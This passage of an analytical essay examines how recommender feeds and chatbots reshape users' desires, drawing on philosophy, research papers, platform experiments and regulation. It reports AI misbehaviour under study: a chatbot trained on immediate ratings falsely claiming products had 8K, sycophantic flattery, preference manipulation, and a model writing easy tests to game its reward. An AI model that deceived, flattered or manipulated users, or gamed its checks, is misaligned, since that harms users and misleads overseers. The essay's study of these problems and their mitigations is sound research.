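Many people buy a Fitbit precisely so that it will motivate them, but their consent doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen objects that people do better when they adjust their values in light of experience. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to move up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable, so he began looking for elegant climbs instead and flourished. A metric that has to mean the same thing for everyone can't be adjusted to one person's experience. He doesn't object to someone using a step count as a tool and sometimes checking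 whether it is helping. He is undecided about whether value capture also harms people by making them less autonomous.

This account fits people who post better than it fits people who only scroll, because scrollers have no score to chase. A feed also adapts to each person, so it isn't standardised. But it adapts to what holds that person's attention, whereas Nguyen adjusted his climbing in response to how his life was going.

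### What about teachers and friends?

Education, friendship and therapy also change people's desires. Nguyen describes a friend who taught him to love jazz, and he is grateful to her. An objection to feeds is too broad if it also applies to what she did.

We can compare the tests that might tell such cases apart by applying them to two routes to the Brand-New Life. In one, the billionaire secretly gives you the pill, and as it takes effect you decide to move. In the other, a friend who lives in the city keeps inviting you to visit. You go reluctantly at first, meet people, try the work, and after two years decide to stay. Both routes leave you with the same desires, equally well satisfied.

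| Test | Secret pill | Friend's invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Would you have agreed to the change beforehand? | No | No |
| Are you glad of it afterwards? | Yes | Yes |
| Do you still approve after learning how it happened and thinking it over? | Yes, if the pill is thorough | Yes |
| Did it happen in an acceptable manner? | No | Yes |

Requiring people to agree beforehand to any change in their desires would rule out both routes and much of what schools do. It would also allow some changes that go badly, such as turning the reluctant poet into a writer who hates his work.

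If a person later approves of how a system changed their desires, that is weak evidence that they are better off, because a system that influences someone thoroughly produces the approval along with the desire. Regret is stronger evidence about how the change affected them, because causing regret would not help a system gain approval.

People can detect shallow influences on their desires by reflecting on them. If you stopped loving the city when you heard about the pill, that would be good evidence against the desire. But Heathwood's pill works so well that you might think it over calmly and conclude that the billionaire had done you a favour.

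The two routes differ only in how they influence you. The friend let you see the city and judge it, and you could have stopped going. Most importantly, her invitations would have failed if life there had been dreary, whereas the pill would have worked anyway. A feed falls in between. Like the friend, it shows people real things that they are free to ignore. But it keeps showing them whatever holds their attention, and this may work just as well when the result is bad for them.

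The way a person's desires were changed doesn't settle whether the person is better off, however. Someone whose wife tricks him into giving up smoking may have a legitimate complaint but also live longer. If your days in the new city would be the same with or without the pill, it is hard to see why the pill should make them worth less. But it does make your satisfaction harder to interpret. Satisfied desires are normally evidence that a life suits someone, because people tend to stop wanting things that disappoint them. After the pill, you would want the life whether or not it suited you, so your satisfaction is little evidence of how well off you are. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of people whose desires a feed has shaped.

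### Choosing for a different self

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people what they could not have learned in any other way and also change what they want. Her best-known example is an invitation to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they love it and you can't understand until you try. But they now have the tastes of vampires, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence about whether you should accept, with your present tastes. Paul suggests that people can choose such a life to discover what it is like and who they will become. That may be a good reason for someone to have a child or move abroad, but it isn't a reason for anyone else to change them without asking.

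Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should weigh up the values of their past, present and future selves. Here is a simplified version with only two of them. Suppose that your present self rates your old life 7 and the Brand-New Life 2. If you stayed, your future self would also rate the old life 7, but if you moved, it would rate the new one 9. With a weight of *w* on your present self, staying is worth 7 and moving is worth

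2w + 9(1 − w).

Moving is better only if *w* is below two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent. The calculation assumes that both selves use the same scale, which is as doubtful here as it was for the two Bobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that deciding how much weight each self should get is hard, and that dividing a person into selves at different times overlooks what makes them one person.

A system that can choose which future self will exist raises a further problem. It could produce a self that rates the new life 20, and moving would then be better for any *w* below 72 per cent. Pettigrew's method is meant to guide people making their own choices, and it offers little protection against someone who can design the selves whose ratings count.

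### Manipulation and paternalism

Any theory that discounts some desires may tempt someone to override them. *Well-being, preference formation and the danger of paternalism* observes that desire theorists sometimes deal with adaptation by being stricter about which desires count, and that this adds to the worry that their theories will encourage paternalistic policies. Suppose a company's system has taught its users to love celebrity gossip. If the company decides that this love is not authentic and shows them documentaries instead, they could reasonably accuse it of paternalism, but they could accuse it of manipulation if it keeps showing them gossip.

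Outsiders cannot always tell which desires are suspect. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance* draws on a project about young people who had rejected higher education. Some people who make that choice may have learned to expect too little of themselves, while others may prefer to repair motorcycles.

The complaint of paternalism is weaker when the company created the desire. A company that has spent a year teaching people to want something can't defend itself just by saying that it respects their wishes. But it still shouldn't ignore those wishes, because people have to live with the result. Replika's users were distressed when the app removed erotic role play, regardless of why they first wanted it. Doubts about where a desire came from seem to be a better reason to ask people about it, or show them alternatives, than to refuse to satisfy it.

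### Agency and the good assistant

Some AI researchers have tried to avoid relying on people's desires. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) that a system can do exactly what people intend and still harm them, because it also influences what they will intend later. They expect such systems to simplify people's goals, since this is easier than solving their harder problems. They define agency as having several worthwhile goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them, and they measure it by adding up the value of the goals still open to a person.

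In one of their simulations, a person repeatedly chooses among four options with the same average reward. Random events push the value of each option up and down, but over 10,000 steps the person usually keeps choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then add an AI system that recommends the option the person values most and slightly raises its value. This nudge is 1/200 as strong as the random pushes, yet one option eventually takes over. Part of the reason is that random pushes mostly cancel out. After 10,000 random pushes of one unit each, a value is typically about 100 units from where it started, while 10,000 nudges of 0.005 units towards the same option add 50. When the system can see only the person's original values, the person's choices still narrow, but more slowly.

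The person in the simulation ends up with more reward than before, which would count as a benefit under a summative desire theory. Mitelut and colleagues call such an outcome catastrophic. But people who marry or devote themselves to the cello give up many other lives without necessarily being worse off. The definition of agency includes only goals that promote well-being, so we can't use it to tell which lost options matter without a theory of welfare.

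They also want to stop a large gain in one goal from outweighing the loss of others, so they multiply the remaining value of any goal that has declined by a penalty factor. This has no effect when a goal is lost completely, because any factor times zero is zero. Suppose four goals are worth 5 each, for a total of 20. An action that raises one goal to 25 and wipes out the rest scores 25, so it still counts as an improvement. Penalizing the amount lost would work better.

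Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to judge the effects on agency, because people can feel in control when they are not. They suggest that systems that chose people's goals for them might be safer than systems that pursued the goals people chose. That would reduce one kind of manipulation, but it would also be very paternalistic.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues instead propose that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, which for a general-purpose assistant means behaving as a good assistant would. Such an assistant would admit that it is unsure what you want, and wouldn't claim to know which of two very different lives is better. It would help you make an informed choice and let your values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating them. If you were considering the Brand-New Life, it could describe the city and suggest a visit, but it would not secretly give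 you the pill or hide your friend's invitations for your own good.

This shifts the question from whose desires count to how to treat a person whose desires are changing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, and want society to settle the standards collectively. They suggest training assistants on people's judgements of how a good assistant behaves. But those judgements can change too. Someone who has spent years with a flattering chatbot may come to think that good assistants flatter.

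## How can a system serve people without producing these outcomes?

The meal-kit company has several ways to stop its sauce from getting sweeter. It could ask customers better questions, limit how hard the software searches for high ratings, or train the software without rewarding it for changing customers' tastes. It could also let customers set limits. Developers of feeds and chatbots have tried or proposed all of these.

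### Asking better questions

Platforms can supplement clicks with short surveys about single items, such as whether a post was worth the reader's time. They can also use quality scores that are the same for every user, such as a rating of whether an item is clickbait. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop that included staff from seven platforms, five of which already used item surveys. Few people answer surveys, so a platform trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4 per cent of the variation.

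Even weak signals of quality can help. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy", people watched 0.5 per cent less after three weeks, but after three months they were watching more than a comparison group. When Facebook removed many quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Platforms therefore have some commercial reason to give up short-term clicks. But both companies measured long-term engagement, which is not the same as benefit to users.

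Effects on well-being are much harder to find. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after it began to favour what it called meaningful social interaction, and found no difference in their general well-being. Such experiments can miss effects that spread beyond individual users, such as when publishers change what they write to suit the ranking.

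Survey wording matters too. People rarely give less than 4 out of 5 when a survey asks whether something was worth their time, so YouTube has offered mostly superlatives as answer choices, up to "absolutely outstanding". A company can also try different questions until the answers support a decision it already wants to make.

Instead of asking, a platform can try to infer value from behaviour. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this at Twitter with a model that treats whether a user values a tweet as a hidden variable *V*, and estimates

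P(V = 1 | everything the user did with the tweet).

The model needs one behaviour, called the anchor, whose meaning is nearly certain. The anchor here is Twitter's "See less often" button, on the assumption that people almost never value a tweet when they press it. Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that users press the button on 1 per cent of the tweets they don't value, whatever else they do with those tweets, and never on tweets they value. If they press it on 0.2 per cent of the tweets they retweet and 0.5 per cent of those they reply to, then they don't value 20 per cent of the tweets they retweet and 50 per cent of those they reply to. Estimates from real Twitter data also rank retweets above replies as evidence of value, and they rank clicks below both.

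The researchers filled in one missing quantity by comparing tweets that Twitter had recommended at random with tweets its algorithm had chosen, and assuming that people valued the algorithm's choices more. They warn that this comparison needs care, because an algorithm trained to get clicks will get more of them for reasons unrelated to value. The anchor also has a limit. People press the button only on things they know they don't want, so someone who has come to love conspiracy theories won't press it on them.

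A platform can also rank posts by their expected effect on society. For six months around the 2024 American election, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X. The study compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives, one of which promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

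Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a better ranking doesn't necessarily reduce engagement. Most of the decline in reported experience came from two of the alternative rankings, one that added news and one that added posts contradicting political stereotypes. The ranking that demoted insults reduced hostility without significantly worsening reported experience. The extension worked only on desktop computers and didn't change the feeds of people outside the trial, so a platform that changed its ranking for all users might see larger effects. Still, the trial shows that a ranking chosen for the public good can make a feed slightly less pleasant to read.

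### Waiting for the consequences

In ordinary RLHF, people rate advice before they know how it will turn out, so a chatbot can improve its ratings by raising their expectations. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing people the outcome before they rate the advice. Because real outcomes take time and may do harm, a language model simulates them. That model doesn't need to see what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

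The researchers trained small chatbots as shop assistants, with other language models playing the customers. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings said that two of them did, while the one trained on simulated hindsight said that none did. They then tested two such chatbots on 200 people, each with a requirement to meet.

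| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for buying something suitable, depending on the price. Right after the conversation, the two groups were almost equally satisfied, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. The purchases were imaginary, though, and participants learned at once whether the product met a simple requirement, whereas the results of a decision like leaving a marriage are harder to simulate.

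Hindsight also helps only if people still want what they wanted before. A shopper who asked for 8K will complain if he gets a lower resolution, but if the chatbot persuades him that 8K is pointless, he will be just as satisfied a month later. False beliefs create the same problem. The Claude users who seemed to have acted on them still rated those conversations highly. Someone a system has already influenced would probably still report a broken promise or wasted money, but would be much less likely to report that their standards had fallen.

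The meal-kit company could partly avoid this problem by asking customers before their first delivery how they want to eat, then asking again a year later and comparing the answers. It could also ask people who have never tried its dinners to judge the recipes. A wide gap in either comparison would give the company a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't show which answers are right, because a year of good cooking can educate someone's palate.

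### Searching less hard

A developer who can't improve the measure can still limit how hard the system pursues it. In *Quantilizers* (2016), the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed that a system should pick at random from the top few per cent of the options that a trusted source would produce, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. Suppose the meal-kit company's chefs write 10,000 recipes, and one contains an addictive ingredient that guarantees the highest predicted rating. Software that maximises predicted ratings will always serve that recipe, while software that picks at random from the top 1 per cent (100 recipes) has a 1 per cent chance of serving it.

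In general, if the system picks from the top fraction *q*, no option becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was under the trusted source. It follows that, for any harm,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source.

The designers don't need to know what the harm is or how to detect it, but they accept a worse result when the measure is sound. In the earlier example with bell-curve values and errors, the best-scoring of 10,000 options had an expected true value of 2.7, compared with about 1.9 for a random pick from the top 1 per cent.

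The guarantee is useful only against harms that are rare to begin with. If 5 per cent of the chefs' recipes are too sweet, all of the top 100 might be, so the formula puts no limit on the risk. Clickbait and flattery are common in ordinary feeds and conversations, so quantilisation would do little to prevent them. Repeated choices also weaken the protection. If the company chooses again every week, it has a 63 per cent chance of serving the addictive recipe at least once in 100 weeks.

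Chatbot developers usually apply a softer limit, RLHF's penalty for moving away from the original, or reference, model. Training maximises

average reward − β × KL,

where KL is the divergence from the reference model and β is the weight of the penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty affected true quality in much the same way as stopping training early.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The penalty depends on the average change across all answers, so a system can make a very rare answer far more common and incur only a small penalty. Suppose the reference model writes a worthless answer once in a trillion times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a million points. If training raises its frequency to one in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 1,000 points, while the KL divergence is only about 0.02. The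 other 999 answers in 1,000 can stay as they were, so users are no better off despite the higher reward. Picking from the top 1 per cent would have kept that answer's frequency to at most one in 10 billion.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined did not seem to have such heavy tails, so the theorem is more a warning than a description of current chatbots. A more ordinary weakness is that the penalty preserves the reference model's faults, so if that model already flatters people, staying close to it won't stop the flattery.

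### Making influence unprofitable

Two other methods let the system optimise but remove its reward for changing people. Suppose the meal-kit software chooses one of three boxes for the first week, then serves the highest-rated dinners it can in the second.

| First box | Rating in week 1 | Rating in week 2 | Rating in week 2 if tastes had not changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual menu | 7 | 7 | 7 |
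| Very sweet menu | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Samples of many dishes | 5 | 10 | 10 |

The sweet menu raises the second rating by changing what customers like, whereas the samples raise it by giving the software information about what customers already like. Software that maximises the total rating over both weeks will choose the sweet menu, which scores 16, compared with 15 for the samples and 14 for the usual menu.

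Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, suggest that designers mark some parts of the world, such as customers' tastes, as "delicate", meaning that the system should not use them as a means to an end. Training then rewards an action only for effects that don't result from changes to the delicate parts. In this example, training would use the last column for the second week, so the totals would become 14, 12 and 15, and the software would send the samples.

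That column is hard to fill in. The company could estimate it by serving sweet dinners to people who had eaten the usual menu the week before. A feed that has shaped its users for years has no such group, so its designers would need a causal model of how posts change people. They would also have to decide which changes count as delicate. A system that gets no credit for changing tastes also gets no credit for educating them.

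Software with no incentive to change people's tastes can still change them. If customers had given sweet dinners an 8 from the start, the sweet menu would score 16 even if their tastes didn't change. The software would serve it for its immediate appeal and change their tastes as a side effect.

The second method, from Google DeepMind, needs no causal model. In *MONA* (2025), short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, Farquhar and colleagues reward each action only for its immediate result and for the approval of an overseer, who judges whether the action is a good idea in the long run. With immediate ratings alone, the software would choose the usual menu for its 7 points and never try the samples. If a dietitian adds 3 points for the samples because she expects them to help, and nothing for the other two options, the software chooses the samples, which now score 8. The sweet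 menu gets 6, because the higher ratings it brings in the second week don't count towards the first week's choice.

In one of the paper's experiments, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, with a reward for passing the tests. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, and training with MONA avoided this. But a system trained this way will miss good long-term plans that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. The overseer must also judge by her own forecasts. If she starts giving extra points to whatever led to high ratings last time, she will again be rewarding the system for changing people's tastes.

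MONA's main weakness for chatbots is that much bad behaviour is rewarded immediately. A flattering answer can get a thumbs-up in the same turn, so a short horizon does nothing to discourage it. MONA is better suited to preventing slow influence, such as building a habit over weeks, than to preventing sycophancy.

### Leaving it to the user

Users can try to steer an algorithm by skipping what they don't want more of. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead they must look for this to be worthwhile. As in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users have two sides. Here the reflective side decides whether to start on an item, and the impulsive side decides how long to stay. Content of type *a* holds everyone's attention for longer, while the user finds type *b* more rewarding. The algorithm is designed to maximize how long people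 stay, so it tends to recommend *a*.

To get *b*, the user has to refuse *a* until the algorithm has learned what she wants. She gives up the reward *r*(*a*) now in order to receive the larger reward *r*(*b*) later. If enough other users are happy with *a*, the algorithm won't change course for anything less than a firm refusal, which pays off only if her horizon is longer than

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

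If *b* is worth 10 to her and *a* is worth 5, she needs to look just over two steps ahead. If *a* is worth 9, she needs to look more than ten steps ahead, because she gives up 9 now to gain only 1 at each later step. A less patient user watches whatever the algorithm favors, so content nearly as good as what she wants is the hardest to escape.

A button for showing disinterest can shorten the required horizon, even if pressing it takes a little effort. Suppose that *b* is worth 10, *a* is worth 9, the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1, and people stay with *a* twice as long as with *b*. The required horizon then falls from 10 steps to 6.5. But the button helps least with the content that is hardest to put down. If people stay with *a* ten times as long as with *b*, even an almost effortless button shortens the horizon by only about 9 per cent.

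Shirali assumes that users know what is good for them and that the algorithm correctly works out their strategy. Neither is fully true in practice, so the real burden may be heavier.

Most people don't use such controls. Cunningham and colleagues report that, on most platforms, no more than a few per cent of users use any ranking control apart from following accounts. They cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72 per cent of people turned it on themselves, but 35 per cent kept it on when it was the default. Most participants in Allcott and colleagues' 2020 experiment did set limits, but a survey had guided them through it. Controls seem to help mainly when a company puts them in front of people or makes the protective setting the default.

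### Training for well-being

Developers could change what the system aims for. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call on companies to offer at least one optional chatbot mode that they train and test for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose the chatbot's role: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. If the chatbot disagreed, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

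For example, a user may keep asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting reply may be reasonable, but weeks of them can help the user put off looking honestly at the situation. The cheapest way to train against this is to score single replies for features psychologists associate with well-being, such as encouraging the user to consider the other person's point of view. A more expensive way is to train a second model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most expensive is to contact people weeks later and favour the kinds of conversation they regretted least.

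The third signal, from follow-up surveys, is closest to the goal but may be too weak to train on. A company would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a difference of 0.05 standard deviations in well-being, and that would compare only two versions of its chatbot. The other signals are easier to collect in large numbers, but they are proxies, and a chatbot could learn to ask about the other person's point of view in every reply because that scores well. Follow-up surveys seem more useful for checking a finished model than for training one.

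Critics can object that developers would be deciding what is good for people. Anderson and colleagues reply that the mode would be optional and reversible, and that its aims would be public, though they concede that defaults and labels can still steer people. Ordinary training isn't neutral either. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that every way of combining different people's preferences involves a choice of values. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent like careful qualifications, a model trained on their combined ratings will be direct with everyone.

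Gârbacea proposes instead that models learn each person's preferences, within safety limits that apply to everyone. That would suit the 40 per cent better and leave developers less to decide. But a system that learns from one person's approval can also gain approval by changing that person, and the proposal lists manipulation and locking in values among its risks.

The objection is a good reason to keep the system's aims narrow. Developers need far fewer opinions about the good life to help someone with a goal she has set herself, such as finishing a degree or drinking less, than to make her flourish. But the objection is not a good reason to keep training on approval alone, since that also serves somebody's idea of a good answer, just less openly.

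Making the mode optional avoids paternalism but reaches fewer people. Users who enjoyed GPT-4o's flattery before OpenAI withdrew it would have had no reason to pick the coach. Judging by the figures on user controls, most other people would probably stay with the default.

### What companies have promised

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published commitments on engagement and dependence. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI said it cares less about how much time people spend than about whether they leave having done what they came to do. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and later that year added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. But OpenAI said in the same post that it looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are also a form of engagement, and some people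 in Kirk and colleagues' trial came to want their chatbot more while liking it less.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026), which sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have, tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their real interest. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. This test is sensible in most cases, but it works poorly when an influence is thorough enough to shape the person's reflection too.

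These documents describe what the companies intend. Outsiders can't see which reward signals went into a model or how much weight each had, and the GPT-4o update showed that a company can make a chatbot more sycophantic without meaning to. Anderson and colleagues propose that developers disclose what each mode optimises for and rerun the same tests after every major update to see whether the model has become more affirming. That would make it easier to check companies' stated intentions, though it would still rely on them to report honestly.

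### What courts and lawmakers have done

American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so people who sue over addiction usually challenge the product's design. *Having struggled with addiction, I'm staying away from AI chatbots* (Szalavitz, 2026) describes one such case, which ended in 2026 with a multi-million-dollar judgment against Facebook and YouTube over claims that social media harms teenagers and leads to addiction and depression. Google and Character.AI also agreed to settle a lawsuit brought by the family of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot. A few million dollars is little to companies of this size, and higher courts can overturn a judgment. But thousands of similar claims are waiting, and the risk of repeated losses could affect how companies design their products.

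California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Legislators dropped a provision in an early draft that would have banned rewards at unpredictable intervals, and the final law still allows companies to train a companion to increase return visits.

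The European Union has gone further on design. Its Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to users' physical and mental well-being. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the act through addictive design, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender. TikTok can contest the finding, but a final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The act also requires these platforms to offer a feed that doesn't use profiling, although few people are likely to switch to it if they treat it like other controls.

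Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, when this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that tricked someone into a ruinous purchase, but it probably wouldn't cover a feed that slowly changed someone's tastes by showing them real videos.

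Other governments restrict access by age. Szalavitz reports that Britain has followed Australia in announcing a ban on a range of social media platforms for under-16s, expected in early 2027, and that China has barred companies from offering virtual companions to minors. Governments can impose such bans without working out which features cause the harm. But the bans also take away whatever good the products do for young people, and they don't change the products for adults.

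Regulators can see infinite scrolling on the screen and order a company to remove it. A system's learned tendency to flatter people, or to steer them towards tastes that are easy to satisfy, isn't visible in this way, and finding it takes data about the same people over a long time. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks. The data could show how people's choices change over the years, but the right to request it doesn't let researchers run the randomised test that would show whether the algorithm caused the change.
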